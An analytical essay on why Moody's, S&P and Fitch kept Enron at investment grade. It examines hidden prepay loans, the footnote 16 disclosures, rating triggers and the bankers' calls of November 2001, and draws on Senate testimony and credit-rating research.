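In October 1999 S&P asked Enron to list all the debts of its off-balance-sheet partnerships, including those Enron had no legal duty to repay. Enron replied with a presentation that it said covered "100%" of these affiliates, "including the kitchen sink". It made a similar presentation in January 2000, when it wanted a rating in the A or even AA range. Under the heading "Top Ten Reasons Enron is Under-Rated", it told S&P that it had a "No Secrets Policy".

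Barone attached both presentations to his testimony. Neither mentioned Chewco, LJM1 or LJM2, three of the partnerships that later became notorious. The two lists of debts were identical except for one column heading, which Enron changed from "1998 LT Debt" (long-term debt) to "LT Debt". Enron could properly leave LJM1 and LJM2 out of figures for 1998, when they did not yet exist, but not out of undated figures in January 2000. Barone assumed that Enron had removed the date deliberately.

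Moody's and Fitch received "kitchen sink" presentations too, and Moody's raised Enron's rating in March 2000 after reviewing one. Diaz complained that the presentation left out entities called Rawhide, Raptor and Braveheart. The complaint is weaker for the Raptors because, by Barone's account, Enron created them after these presentations.

Over the years, S&P added between $2 billion and $4 billion of debt-like obligations to Enron's reported debt before judging the company. It left out the bank loans because it did not know about them.

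Enron called these loans prepays. In an ordinary prepay, a customer pays now for goods that the seller will deliver later. Roach (2002), in *The Role of the Financial Institutions in Enron's Collapse*, his testimony as chief investigator of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, said that Enron had raised more than $8 billion this way over about six years. Most of it came from J.P. Morgan Chase and Citigroup. About $4 billion was outstanding at the end of 2000. (Barone also spoke of almost $4 billion, but he took his figure from a newspaper's count of such loans between 1992 and 2001.)

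Here is a simplified prepay with invented numbers:

1. A bank pays $100 million to an offshore company, which promises to deliver 20 million units of gas in a year.
2. The offshore company pays the $100 million to Enron, which promises to deliver the same gas to it.
3. Enron and the bank also sign a swap. In a year, Enron will pay the bank a fixed $107 million, and the bank will pay Enron whatever 20 million units of gas then cost.
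4. A year later Enron delivers the gas, the offshore company passes it to the bank, and Enron and the bank settle the swap.

If gas then costs $3 a unit, Enron delivers gas worth $60 million and pays the bank another $47 million. If gas costs $8, Enron delivers gas worth $160 million and the bank pays it $53 million. Either way, Enron gives up $107 million for the $100 million it received a year earlier, so the deal is a loan at 7 percent interest. In many of the real deals, the parties settled on paper without delivering anything.

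Without the swap, this would have been a real trade, because somebody would have gained or lost when the price of gas changed. Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, had written criteria for telling trades from loans. Roach reduced them to four tests: the three parties had to be independent, their contracts could not be linked, somebody had to bear the risk of a price change, and each party needed a business reason to trade. Enron's prepays failed all four. On its tax returns, Enron treated the same deals as loans so that it could deduct the interest.

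The banks helped make the offshore companies in Enron's prepay deals look independent. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Knowledge and Participation of Financial Institutions in Enron Prepays*, Chase controlled one called Mahonia, and Citigroup controlled one called Delta. Neither seems to have had employees or an office. In September 2001 Andersen wanted a letter confirming Mahonia's independence. On a recorded call, Chase and Enron employees discussed keeping Chase's name off the letter and sending it from "a separate fax number".

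Enron reported the money from its prepays as part of roughly $20 billion of trading liabilities, and readers of its accounts could not pick it out. Andersen suggested fuller disclosure, but Enron's chief accounting officer, Rick Causey, refused. The agencies' analysts told the subcommittee's staff that they had not known about the prepays until after the bankruptcy. This is believable, because even the lenders did not know the total. When Chase employees learned in October 2001 that Enron owed $5 billion on prepays, far more than they had expected, one wrote to another, "shutup and delete this email".

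A lender that knew about its own prepays could still see that the published accounts were badly wrong. Citigroup's investment bank estimated in November 1999 that Enron's debt was 38 percent higher than reported. By April 2001 it estimated that the debt was 57 to 92 percent higher than reported. Citigroup later said that its 1999 analysis might have counted some debts twice.

### What rating would honest accounts have earned?

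Staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations recalculated Enron's accounts for 2000 as if it had reported the prepays as loans. *Accounting Treatment of Prepays; Effect of Enron's Financial Statement*, an appendix to Roach's testimony, gives their method. They added $4 billion to Enron's debt. They also subtracted about $1.5 billion from its funds flow, an adjusted measure of the cash its operations produced, because Enron had borrowed $1.9 billion through prepays that year and repaid $0.4 billion. They assumed that it paid 5 percent interest on the hidden debt, or $200 million a year.

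| Enron in 2000 | As reported | With prepays counted as loans |
|---|---|---|
| Debt | $10.2 billion | $14.2 billion |
| Debt as a share of total capital | 40.9% | 49.0% |
| Funds flow from operations | $3.25 billion | $1.72 billion |
| Interest and similar payments | $1.06 billion | $1.26 billion |
| Interest coverage | 4.07 | 2.37 |

Interest coverage measures how many times a company's cash flow could cover its payments to lenders. It is funds flow plus interest and similar payments, divided by those payments. Enron's reported figure was typical of a company rated A-, and the corrected figure of one rated BBB-, three notches lower. Debt as a share of capital also worsened by about three notches. The staff took the typical values for each rating from an internal Enron presentation, so they are only a rough guide to how the agencies would have judged the company.

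Enron's actual rating was BBB+, one notch below what its reported coverage suggested. Barone explained that S&P had marked the company down for its volatile businesses and risky transactions. On the corrected ratios alone, the agencies would have rated Enron BBB-, the lowest investment grade. Keeping the one-notch markdown would have lowered that to BB+, which is junk. The junk rating seems somewhat more likely, since honest accounting would not have made the businesses less volatile. But Enron might have avoided it by selling shares to reduce its debt, as it had done before to protect its rating.

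The agencies would have reacted more strongly if they had caught Enron hiding the loans. Barone wrote that nobody could trust a company that concealed $4 billion of debt, and he told the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs that S&P would have withdrawn the rating. Diaz and Pellecchia said their agencies would have rated Enron lower well before 2001. All three had an interest in saying so, because it blamed Enron's concealment.

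### Footnote 16

Enron disclosed some information about Fastow's partnerships in footnote 16 to its 2000 accounts. It reported transactions with partnerships "whose general partner's managing member is a senior officer of Enron", which meant that an Enron executive controlled the business on the other side of the deal. Enron named neither the executive nor the partnerships, which it called "the Related Party", and said its management considered the terms reasonable.

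The most revealing passage is about hedges, contracts in which some new entities agreed to cover losses on some of Enron's investments. Enron had first given the entities about $1.2 billion of assets, including 3.7 million of its own shares, the right to receive up to 18 million more in 2003, and $150 million of its own promises to pay. Enron then recorded about $500 million of revenue from the contracts, offsetting falls in the value of the investments.

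A patient reader could see the flaw in this. An insurer needs its own money, but these entities seem to have held mostly Enron shares and promises from Enron. If the share price fell far enough, they could not pay, and Enron would have to recognize the losses after all.

Further down, Enron reported that it had sold unused optical cable to the Related Party for $100 million, $70 million of it initially on credit, and had made $67 million on the sale. Off Wall Street singled out that deal in May 2001.

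Even a careful reader could not tell from the footnote who the officer was, how much he earned from the partnerships, or whether the entities could meet their obligations. The Powers Report, which a special committee of Enron's board published in February 2002, called disclosures like this one "obtuse". Diaz compared the footnote with that report before he testified and still found it difficult to understand exactly what Enron had been doing.

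The agencies' analysts had read the footnote at the time. Moody's and Fitch told staff of the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs that they did not know precisely which deals it described. They cared only about the effect on Enron's cash, which they believed the company had reported elsewhere. S&P's analysts assumed the footnote was about the Osprey and Marlin trusts and did not check. They had some reason to doubt this, because Enron mentioned Whitewing, another affiliate S&P knew, as separate from the Related Party.

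Enron's proxy statement would have corrected them. Companies send this document to shareholders before the annual meeting, and it must contain additional information about insiders' dealings with the company. In the proxy statement it filed on March 27, 2001, Enron named LJM2, reported numerous transactions with it, and identified Fastow as its general partner. S&P's analysts told the committee's staff that they did not read Enron's proxy statements and did not know how the information in them might differ from the 10-K.

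Barone testified that Enron had concealed LJM2 from S&P. Enron had done so in its private presentations, but it had also named LJM2 in its public proxy statement. More than six months before the *Wall Street Journal* story, S&P could have compared the proxy statement with Enron's supposedly complete "kitchen sink" list and found that the list was incomplete. S&P would not have learned about the prepays this way, but it would have had a good reason to stop taking Enron's word.

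Fitch apparently knew about the LJM deals already. Pellecchia, its main Enron analyst, testified that Enron had presented them to Fitch as a way to transfer risk to sophisticated investors. Fitch had also rated notes backed by a pool of Enron's loans. According to Senator Levin, who relied on the Powers Report, LJM2 bought about $20 million of the lowest-rated notes at the end of 1999 because no outside buyer wanted them. When Levin asked whether Enron had guaranteed the notes, Pellecchia did not know, and said he was a corporate analyst, not a specialist in such deals.

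### What the agencies could have demanded

Outsiders could not see how much Enron's trading earned, because the company combined trading results with those of other businesses and investments in its wholesale division. The agencies asked for separate results. Pamela Stumpp, the chief credit officer of Moody's, told the committee's staff that such information was "fundamental" to a credit analysis. Enron said it did not have that detail, and the agencies accepted this.

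The committee's staff thought the reply was either untrue or a sign of serious trouble, since managers need to know how each of their businesses is doing. Either should have worried a lender, and the agencies did not have to prove which was true before acting.

The rating agencies also had a better claim to an answer than other outsiders. Enron could cite Regulation FD to refuse an equity analyst who asked privately for the trading results, but the agencies were exempt from that rule. Enron also badly wanted good ratings from them. Glenn Reynolds, head of the independent credit research firm CreditSights, testified that he could hardly recall another case in which the agencies had "such commanding leverage to extract information" and achieved so little with it. Reynolds sold competing research, but the agencies' own account of the trading figures supports him.

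The agencies left several other questions unasked:

- **Rating triggers:** The agencies knew about the triggers for Osprey and Marlin but never asked for a complete list, so a $690 million obligation surprised them in November 2001. S&P did not ask about others even then.
- **Loans in the form of trades:** Barone and his colleague Shipman had never specifically asked Enron to list derivatives that worked like loans. They could not remember whether they had consulted S&P's own derivatives experts.
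- **Trading partners:** Reynolds said that the agencies should first have found out how much credit each trading partner was extending to Enron, and so how much cash it might need if they all demanded collateral. Analysts of brokerage firms asked this routinely, but it was less common for utilities.

A specific question is harder to evade than a general request for everything important, and a false answer is easier to expose later. Enron might still have lied in reply, as it had when it told S&P that its list of affiliates was complete. But its staff evidently worried about specific questions, since one internal presentation called prepays "a sensitive topic" for the agencies and warned that the company might not be able to keep limiting disclosure.

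The strongest threat the agencies could make was to withdraw the rating. S&P had a policy of issuing no rating if it lacked the information to form a clear opinion. Moody's made its ratings conditional on being satisfied with the information the company supplied. All three agencies told the committee's staff that they could have withdrawn Enron's rating over inadequate information, but had never mentioned this possibility to Enron.

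The agencies had an especially good opportunity to demand more information in early 2000, when Enron was campaigning for an upgrade. Moody's raised the rating, but it could have refused to consider an upgrade until it had seen the trading results. The refusal would have been private and would have left Enron's existing rating in place.

All three agencies treated Enron's complexity as a reason for a lower rating. Pellecchia told the senators that the complexity had helped to keep Enron in the BBB range. Lowering a rating this way is sensible under ordinary uncertainty, when the missing facts might be somewhat better or worse than expected. It works badly when a company chooses which facts to leave out, because those are likely to be the worst ones.

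By October 2001 Moody's had direct evidence that it could not rely on Enron's managers, who had wrongly assured it that no writedown was coming. Diaz testified that the $1.2 billion reduction in equity puzzled Moody's, and that Enron's explanation, which described its complicated hedges, did not satisfy it. The committee's staff were harsher, concluding that neither Moody's nor S&P had made any effort to get a coherent explanation. Diaz's account is close to theirs, because he acknowledged that Moody's then concentrated on how much cash Enron had left.

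### Was it "a fraud problem"?

Barone defended S&P, telling Senator Jim Bunning that "this was not a ratings problem. This was a fraud problem." He also said that the agencies were not forensic accountants and could not issue subpoenas. He is right about the prepays. To work out how the prepays functioned, the Senate subcommittee needed more than a million pages of documents, many of them subpoenaed, as well as the banks' emails and recorded calls. An ordinary review of Enron's accounts would not have produced that evidence.

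The defense is much weaker for the rest. Proxy statements are public, so no one needs a subpoena to read them. A rating agency also doesn't need evidence of fraud to act. If a company won't supply information that the agency considers fundamental, the agency can take the serious step of saying that it is unable to rate the company.

Barone also argued that companies have an interest in telling the agencies the truth, because the market will lose confidence in a company caught lying. Senator Thompson called this "a chicken-and-egg deal" and suggested that executives might prefer to minimize bad news and hope that things improved. Barone's argument holds for a healthy company that expects to borrow for decades, but lying risks much less for a company that would lose its rating if it told the truth.

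Schwarcz, the law professor who defended the agencies, told the committee that ratings "do not cover the risk of fraud". That limit could be reasonable if investors understood it. But a bondholder loses the same money whether a borrower fails through fraud or bad luck, and the laws that relied on ratings made no exception for fraud. The agencies also cited their low default rates as proof that their methods worked, and those rates presumably included companies that had lied.

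Diaz was more candid when asked about footnote 16. He said that Moody's "could have dug more" into it and agreed to do so in future. He also blamed Enron for misleading Moody's, and called the company an anomaly. His admission carries more weight than Barone's denial because it went against his employer's interest when the agencies were facing criticism and possible regulation. Moody's also said it would pay more attention to how aggressive a company's accounting was, although the agencies' analysts had resisted the idea that this was part of their job during the staff interviews.

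Better questions might have led to a lower rating in the spring of 2001, or Enron might have answered them with more lies. Asking them would at least have made it difficult for S&P to give its public assurances of November 2.

### Who relied on whom

The agencies said they relied on Enron's auditor to check its accounting, and others relied on the agencies. Senator Lieberman recalled that a Wall Street analyst at the February hearing had defended his "buy" recommendation partly by citing the agencies' confidence in Enron. The analyst believed the agencies had inside information about Enron's debts that he lacked. They did have some, but Pellecchia testified that what Enron told Fitch about its off-balance-sheet debts and guarantees matched what it told the public.

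| Who | Whom they relied on | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Arthur Andersen | Enron's managers, and the banks' letters about Mahonia and Delta | Andersen also earned fees from Enron for consulting and internal audits |
| Rating agencies | Andersen and Enron's managers | They did not test the answers they received |
| Equity analysts | Andersen, Enron's managers and the agencies | They assumed that the agencies had seen more |
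| SEC | Auditors, boards and other gatekeepers | It reviewed none of Enron's annual filings after the one for 1997 |
| Bond rules | Rating agencies | They treated the rating as settling the question |

Andersen was a poor auditor to rely on. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that Enron's board had failed to ensure the auditor's independence. Andersen also knew what the prepays were for. An internal Andersen email from December 1998 described Enron as looking for ways "to get cash in the door without accounting for it as debt".

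The agencies relied on other people's judgment again in November, when they decided that the merger would probably go ahead. Fitch was reassured because Dynegy, a direct competitor, was familiar with Enron's business. Moody's was reassured partly because the banks were strongly motivated to complete the deal. Diaz later said he did not think Dynegy or the banks had known how bad Enron's condition was. Individual banks knew about their own disguised loans, but no bank seems to have known about all of them.

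Watchers who all depend on the same source provide less protection than watchers who work independently. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 companies are hiding large debts, and that an auditor, a rating agency, an equity analyst and a regulator each examine every company. If each has a 70 percent chance of catching a company that is hiding debts, and they work independently, all four will miss such a company only 0.8 percent of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3), so probably none of the 20 will escape detection.

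Now suppose that only the auditor investigates and the other three work from the audited accounts. When the auditor misses the debts, each of the others has just a 5 percent chance of noticing them. All four miss the debts about 26 percent of the time (0.3 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95), so about five of the 20 companies go undetected. The auditor alone would have missed six, so the other three together catch only about one more. But an investor who sees four approvals may think the danger is almost gone.

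Real watchers are never fully independent, and a skillful fraud can deceive several of them separately. But one watcher with its own evidence can be more useful than three without it. If only the rating agency did its own checks, and it caught half of the companies that the auditor missed, just three of the 20 would go undetected. In Enron's case, those checks would have meant reading the proxy statement and refusing to rate the company without seeing its trading results.

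## Did rating agencies hold back because a downgrade would bring Enron down?

The rating agencies knew that a junk rating could destroy Enron, and this probably made them more cautious in November 2001. But it does not seem to be the main reason they kept Enron at investment grade. Moody's was ready to cut the company to junk on November 8 and changed its mind when Dynegy and the banks made the merger harder to abandon. The agencies were sincere but too hopeful about the merger, which explains most of what they did that month. Their slowness in October had more to do with a general preference for stable ratings.

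### What a downgrade would set off

A rating trigger is a contract clause that makes debt fall due or collateral payable after a downgrade. It protects the lender but drains the borrower's cash just when cash is scarce. *Feedback Effects of Credit Ratings* (Manso, 2011) cites a 2002 Moody's survey in which 87.5 percent of firms reported having such clauses. Staff of the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs described three large triggers at Enron.

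| Enron's obligation | Amount | What made it fall due |
|---|---|---|
| Note to an affiliated partnership | $690 million | A cut to BBB- by S&P |
| Osprey trust | $2.4 billion | A share price below a set level, and a junk rating from any one of the three agencies |
| Marlin trust | $915 million | The same two conditions |

On November 9, S&P cut Enron to BBB-, which was still above junk, and this gave the partnership the right to demand repayment of the $690 million note by November 27. S&P had never heard of this clause, so it can't have been trying to avoid triggering it. Enron's new managers told S&P that they had not known about it either. On November 20, the day after Enron disclosed the demand, S&P reaffirmed the rating and said it believed Enron could cope.

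The agencies knew about the Osprey and Marlin triggers. Barone of S&P told the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs that these contracts required both a low share price and a downgrade to junk, so that a general fall in the stock market could not set them off. According to Senator Levin, on May 5, 2001, Enron's shares fell below the level set for Osprey. From then on, only the rating protected Enron from having to repay $2.4 billion. Levin asked whether S&P had considered a downgrade that day. "Not at all," Barone said, because shares fall for many reasons and Enron was still three notches above junk. He agreed that the agencies controlled the remaining condition.

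Together the two trusts could demand $3.3 billion, more than twice the $1.5 billion in cash that came with the merger. Enron had drawn the last of its available credit in late October, so it had no obvious way to pay.

Enron also risked losing its trading partners, who could stop dealing with it whether or not their contracts mentioned ratings. Glenn Reynolds of CreditSights told the senators that debt "hurts you" but "lack of liquidity kills you," and he thought a run by these partners finally killed the company.

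### The calls of November 8

As Diaz recalled, Moody's rating committee met on the evening of November 7 and decided to cut Enron from Baa2 to Ba2, two notches into junk. Moody's planned to announce the downgrade the next morning. Diaz told the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs that the rating committee was aware of the consequences for Enron.

The committee's staff gave a slightly different order of events, based on an account that Moody's lawyers supplied the day before the hearing. In that version, Moody's received the merger terms on November 8 and thought that Dynegy and the two banks financing the deal, Citigroup and J.P. Morgan Chase, could back out too easily. Moody's warned Enron that it was seriously considering a junk rating, and its chief executive, John Rutherfurd, then began to get phone calls.

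The Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs staff report describes these contacts one by one. Robert Rubin, a former Treasury secretary who chaired Citigroup's executive committee, and Michael Carpenter, who ran its investment bank, called Rutherfurd together. Rubin dropped off the line before the conversation started, and he and Rutherfurd did not discuss the matter later. Carpenter said he was concerned about a downgrade. Rutherfurd replied that he did not get involved in ratings and had Debra Perry, a senior Moody's executive, call Carpenter back. Perry then met William Harrison, the chief executive of J.P. Morgan Chase, and another banker, James Lee. Lee mentioned that William McDonough of the Federal Reserve might call, but McDonough never did. Richard Grasso, the head of the New York Stock Exchange, left a message for Rutherfurd, who called back too late to matter.

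Lee, Harrison and Dynegy agreed to change the terms. They removed a "material adverse change" clause, which lets a buyer withdraw if the other company's business gets much worse. They also took rating triggers out of the financing agreement and gave Enron's and Dynegy's bonds equal rank in the combined company. Moody's also understood that Enron would get up to $1 billion of new equity. On November 9, Moody's cut Enron's rating by one notch, to Baa3, instead of the three it had planned.

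Diaz said that the new terms, not the calls, had influenced this decision. He told the senators that Moody's had held back its press release that morning because it had heard the deal was changing, and that the bankers called during the day to get Moody's to listen to the new terms. Senator Thompson said he was not sure what the callers were doing if they weren't trying to influence the rating.

The denial is plausible, since the changes were substantial and dealt with the weakness Moody's had complained about. But nearly all the evidence comes from Moody's, and Diaz was not on the calls from Rubin and Grasso. The effect of the calls is also hard to separate from that of the new terms, because some of the bankers who wanted Moody's to wait could also change the deal. The record doesn't show whether Moody's would have been as patient with less powerful callers.

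Senator Bennett said he understood that Rubin had also called the Treasury. All three agencies testified that no government official had contacted them. S&P said no banks had called it about the merger either. Pellecchia of Fitch said that probably every major bank had called him between October and December, but none had pressed him on the rating.

Moody's threat of a downgrade led two huge banks and Dynegy to rewrite parts of a $9 billion merger within about a day. Earlier, Enron had refused for years to show the rating agencies its trading results, and none of them had threatened any consequences.

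### The case that the agencies were afraid

Jonathan Macey, a Cornell law professor, made the most direct case that the agencies held back for this reason, at the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs hearing. He compared it to a game of chicken, in which Enron could ask the agencies whether they wanted to be responsible for its death. Senator Lieberman agreed that an agency with the power to bring down a company might hesitate to use it. Macey proposed tying contracts with rating triggers to the extra interest that investors demand on a company's bonds instead, so that no agency would have to make that decision. Steven Schwarcz of Duke objected that this works only for heavily traded bonds, and cited a study that found ratings more reliable.

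Macey was reasoning from the agencies' incentives, not from knowledge of their meetings. The other outside critics on his panel did not take up the idea. When Lieberman asked why the agencies did not use their power, Reynolds suggested habit and a sense that their dealings with companies were confidential. Schwarcz pointed instead to Enron's deception.

S&P itself supplied better evidence in December 2001, when it published a report on rating triggers a few days after the bankruptcy. In the report, which Manso quotes, S&P explained that triggers typically did not affect a company's rating. "To lower a rating because we might lower it makes little sense," it wrote, especially if the cut would trip the trigger. S&P corrected this policy in October 2004. Manso also cites a 2010 study by Kraft, which found that agencies are reluctant to downgrade borrowers with rating triggers.

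But S&P's policy was about avoiding circular reasoning. It did not protect a company from a downgrade if the business had deteriorated for other reasons. Barone's testimony is also hard to reconcile with the policy, since he said that S&P did take the Osprey and Marlin triggers into account and counted part of the trusts' debts as Enron's. He added that there was "a heightened awareness" of a trigger's effects as a company got closer to it.

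Senator Bennett came closest to asking the agencies whether fear had held them back when he asked if they had understood how crucial the triggers were and if this had affected their decisions. Diaz answered that the consequences would not have stopped Moody's from cutting Enron to junk. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the bankers' behavior supports him. People as senior as Rubin and Harrison would hardly have phoned the chief executive of Moody's unless they believed the agency was about to cut the rating.

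The timing of S&P's downgrade on November 28 is also some evidence against the idea that fear of being blamed for Enron's collapse held S&P back. If S&P had mainly wanted to avoid blame, it could have waited a few hours for Dynegy to call off the merger first. But S&P may have thought by then that Enron could not be saved, so the timing is weaker evidence about the weeks before.

### The forecast that the merger would succeed

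The agencies acknowledged that from November 9 only the merger kept Enron at investment grade. Barone said S&P had put the chance of success at "much greater" than 50/50 and would have lowered the rating if it had thought the odds were even. He dated this judgment to November 1 or 2, but the staff of the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs wrote that Enron told S&P about the merger around November 5. The earlier date may be a mistake. If it is right, S&P was already counting on an unannounced merger when it assured investors on November 2 that Enron held no more surprises.

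Diaz described three conditions: the merger had to go through, it had to give Enron enough cash to survive, and the combined company had to deserve an investment-grade rating. Senator Bennett pointed out that all three had to come true. If each had a 90 percent chance and they were independent, the chance of all three was 73 percent; at 80 percent each, it was 51 percent. The conditions were related, so the true figure could have been higher. But even if each condition was fairly likely, the combined risk was far greater than investors expect from an investment-grade bond.

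Bond prices give a rough check on whether the agencies' forecast that the merger would succeed was honest. Macey testified that Enron's bonds fell from $85 to $35 in the two weeks before they lost investment grade. Suppose investors expected to get $100 if the merger succeeded and $20 if it failed. A price of $85 then implies an 81 percent chance of success, and a price of $35 implies 19 percent. (If they expected $30 after a failure, the figures are 79 and 7 percent.) In mid-November, bond investors were apparently about as optimistic as the agencies. By the last week of the month, they mostly expected the merger to fail, but the ratings had not changed.

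The agencies also had plenty of reason to change their minds. Enron disclosed the $690 million demand on November 19 and was losing a lot of cash. Pellecchia said that when Fitch called Enron's condition without the merger "untenable" on November 21, Enron and Dynegy had told Fitch they were still committed to the deal, though on terms that gave Enron's shareholders less.

Fitch's blunt warning, combined with an unchanged BBB- rating, fits an honest forecast and a fear of the triggers almost equally well. The warning makes it harder to believe that Fitch was hiding the danger, because an agency desperate to prevent a run would be unlikely to publish such a warning about a company whose trading partners were already nervous. But only the letter rating could set off the Osprey and Marlin clauses, so Fitch could also have left it unchanged to inform investors without making $3.3 billion fall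 due.

Macey complained that investors needed to know what would happen if the merger failed, but Fitch and S&P had told them on November 9. The agencies did not give investors a probability that the merger would fail, which would have been more useful than either the letter rating or the warning.

### The preference for stable ratings

Barone told the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs that the market expects "a tempered, deliberate approach" from a rating agency. Diaz said that large asset managers had told Moody's they liked stable ratings and wanted a company in distress to have a chance to fix its problems if it was likely to succeed. These conversations took place after the bankruptcy, so they don't show what Moody's was thinking in November, but its customers had probably wanted stability for years.

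This preference explains the agencies' behavior in October quite well. Moody's and S&P told the committee's staff that the *Wall Street Journal* stories about Fastow's partnerships were only allegations, and that they did not want to judge until they had all the facts. Waiting for facts is a reasonable rule for a long-term rating, but a poor one when a company depends on the confidence of its trading partners, who can leave because of an allegation alone.

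A preference for stable ratings explains the agencies' behavior in November less well. An agency with that preference tries to ignore temporary trouble and rate a company on its lasting strength. By November 8, Moody's believed that Enron no longer deserved investment grade on its own, so it was overlooking lasting weakness because a rescue was possible. The cuts of five notches or more on November 28 were not gradual either.

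An analyst who followed the custom of giving a troubled company time to recover could arrive at the same rating as one who feared that a downgrade would bring it down. Because the agencies kept their committees' deliberations confidential, we can't fully separate the two motives.

### How a rating can confirm itself

Suppose, using invented numbers, that Enron has a 70 percent chance of surviving the next year with an investment-grade rating but only a 10 percent chance with a junk rating, because a junk rating makes the trusts' debts fall due and scares off trading partners. Suppose also that an agency gives investment grade to any company more likely than not to survive. Either rating would then be correct, because Enron would probably survive if rated investment grade and probably fail if rated junk.

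But the 50 percent standard is much too lenient. About 2 percent of companies just below investment grade default each year, by Diaz's figures, so an investment-grade company should have at least a 98 percent chance of surviving the next year. The table shows which ratings are correct under each standard.

| Survival with investment grade | Survival with junk | Correct rating if the standard is 50% | Correct rating if the standard is 98% |
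|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 10% | Either | Junk only |
| 45% | 10% | Junk only | Junk only |
| 99% | 10% | Either | Either |

The danger that a downgrade would itself bring a company down justifies a higher rating only if the company would be safe with that rating. That could be true of a sound company with badly written contracts, but it was not true of Enron in November, when its survival depended on a merger that might fail. Keeping Enron at investment grade may still have been the kinder choice, but it understated the risk.

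The model also shows why ratings can collapse all at once. Under the lenient standard, a fall in the chance of survival from 70 to 45 percent makes junk the only correct rating, and the junk rating then lowers that chance to 10 percent. Moderately bad news, such as merger terms that give the buyer more ways to back out, can therefore lead to a very large downgrade. Barone's remark about 50/50 odds suggests that S&P's standard was closer to the lenient one.

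Two theories develop this idea. The first version of one, *Credit Ratings as Coordination Mechanisms* (Boot and Milbourn 2002), mentions Enron's trust agreements and adds that Enron's merger with Dynegy was also conditional on an investment-grade rating. If that condition still applied after November 8, Moody's could not have cut Enron to junk and then waited to see what Dynegy did, because the cut would have given Dynegy a reason to abandon the merger.

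In this theory, lenders can't see whether a company will choose a safe project or a risky one, but their expectations can determine its choice. Suppose the company borrows $100, interest rates are zero, the safe project always returns $135, and the risky one has an 80 percent chance of returning $140 and otherwise returns nothing. Lenders who expect the safe project ask for $100 back. The company then keeps $35 from the safe project or an average of $32 from the risky one, so it chooses the safe one. Lenders who expect the risky project ask for $125, to make up for the times they get nothing. The company then keeps $10 from the safe project or an average of $12 from the risky one, so it chooses the risky one.

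A rating can settle which of these happens if enough investors must follow it. In this example, if more than 40 percent of the lenders charge the lower price because of a good rating, the company prefers the safe project, so the other lenders can safely charge the lower price too. The published article, *Credit Ratings as Coordination Mechanisms* (Boot, Milbourn and Schmeits, 2006), emphasizes the unwritten bargain behind this, in which an agency puts a company on watch, the company promises to deal with the problem, and the agency confirms the rating if it does. That is close to what happened on November 8, when Moody's held off on a junk rating in return for a firmer merger.

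Manso (2013), in *Feedback effects of credit ratings*, assumes instead that the company pays more interest as its rating falls and that its shareholders decide when to default. A stricter agency raises the company's interest payments, so the shareholders default sooner, which makes the strict rating accurate. A more lenient rating can also be accurate. In a numerical example in the 2011 version of the paper, Manso found that bankruptcy costs were about 10 percent of the company's asset value with a strict agency and almost nothing with a lenient one.

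Manso concluded that agencies should care about whether a company survives as well as whether its rating is accurate. A small fee that the company pays for as long as it survives would give them a reason to. This is an unusual argument for the issuer-pays model, and it works only if the fee matters much less to the agency than its reputation. Manso also criticized the stress tests that Moody's announced in 2002, which check whether a company could survive if its rating triggers went off. A company can fail such a test and still deserve its rating, because the triggers may never go off unless an agency downgrades it.

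Neither theory fits Enron well. In Manso's model, the agency can observe the company's cash flow, and Boot and colleagues study risks that a company has yet to choose. Enron had hidden its debts and already lost the money, and a good rating could not undo that. Manso's model also predicts that agencies competing to be accurate will become strict when a contract uses the lowest rating, as Enron's trusts did, because one strict agency is enough to harm the company. All three agencies waited until November 28 to downgrade Enron to junk, which suggests that none of them was competing very hard to be first.

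Later research supports the idea that a downgrade can itself harm a company, but it also gives reasons against leniency. *Credit Ratings and Investments* (Bayona, Peia and Vlahu, 2023) found that ratings in laboratory games affected companies mainly by changing what participants expected other investors to do, rather than what they thought of the companies themselves. *Credit Rating Inflation and Firms' Investments* (Goldstein and Huang, 2020) showed that generous ratings can make the economy less efficient by letting more weak firms "gamble for resurrection", or take big risks with lenders' money because they have little left to lose.

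Leniency also creates a bad incentive, as Macey's game of chicken illustrates. If agencies avoid downgrading companies with dangerous rating triggers, a company can protect its rating by agreeing to more of them.

### Who gained and who lost from the delay

If the merger had succeeded, almost everyone would have gained from the agencies' delay in downgrading Enron. In the model above, an investment-grade rating raises the chance of survival by 60 percentage points. If bankruptcy would destroy $5 billion of value, keeping that rating saves $3 billion on average. The merger failed, so the delay mostly moved losses from one group to another.

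Investors who sold in November gained at the expense of those who bought. Someone who paid $85 for an Enron bond in the middle of the month had lost almost 60 percent on paper by the time the agencies cut it to junk. Funds limited to investment-grade bonds could still buy Enron's until November 28, and the rating gave other funds some comfort. Small shareholders were at a further disadvantage because they probably did not know about the Osprey and Marlin triggers, as Barone told the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs. He said S&P would have breached confidentiality by disclosing them.

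Trading partners who acted quickly gained as well. Burchett (2026), in *Enron’s counterparties treated big as safe*, recalls that by the end most of the companies he worked with were refusing to trade with Enron. The careful ones had demanded collateral, shortened their contracts and bought replacement hedges. He thinks Enron's slow decline helped prevent a chain of failures by giving the market time to back away. Burchett is a risk consultant trying to patent a way of ranking trading partners, so he has a commercial reason to praise early movers, but his account of what they did is believable.

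That time was expensive for creditors who could not end their dealings with Enron. Cash that Enron gave one trading partner as collateral was no longer available to pay bondholders or suppliers. Some retailers and factories had fixed their gas prices for years ahead through Enron, and they suddenly lost that protection against price changes. An earlier junk rating would have warned them, but it might also have started the rush for collateral before they could react.

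### Would a downgrade in the spring have done less damage?

A small downgrade in the spring of 2001 would probably have been much safer than a large one in November. A cut from BBB+ to BBB would not have set off any of the three triggers in the table. A cut to junk would have been riskier, especially after May 5, when Enron's share price no longer protected it from having to repay Osprey.

Even then, Enron would have had a better chance of raising the money in the spring than in November. Its shares cost almost $60 in May, so to raise the $4 billion to cover all three obligations, it would have had to sell about 67 million new shares, or 8 percent of the number it already had. At the November 8 price of $8.41, it would have had to sell 476 million, or 54 percent. In the spring it also still had the $3 billion of credit that it used up in October. Diaz said a junk rating was fatal for Enron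 because of the triggers and because everyone was running from the company.

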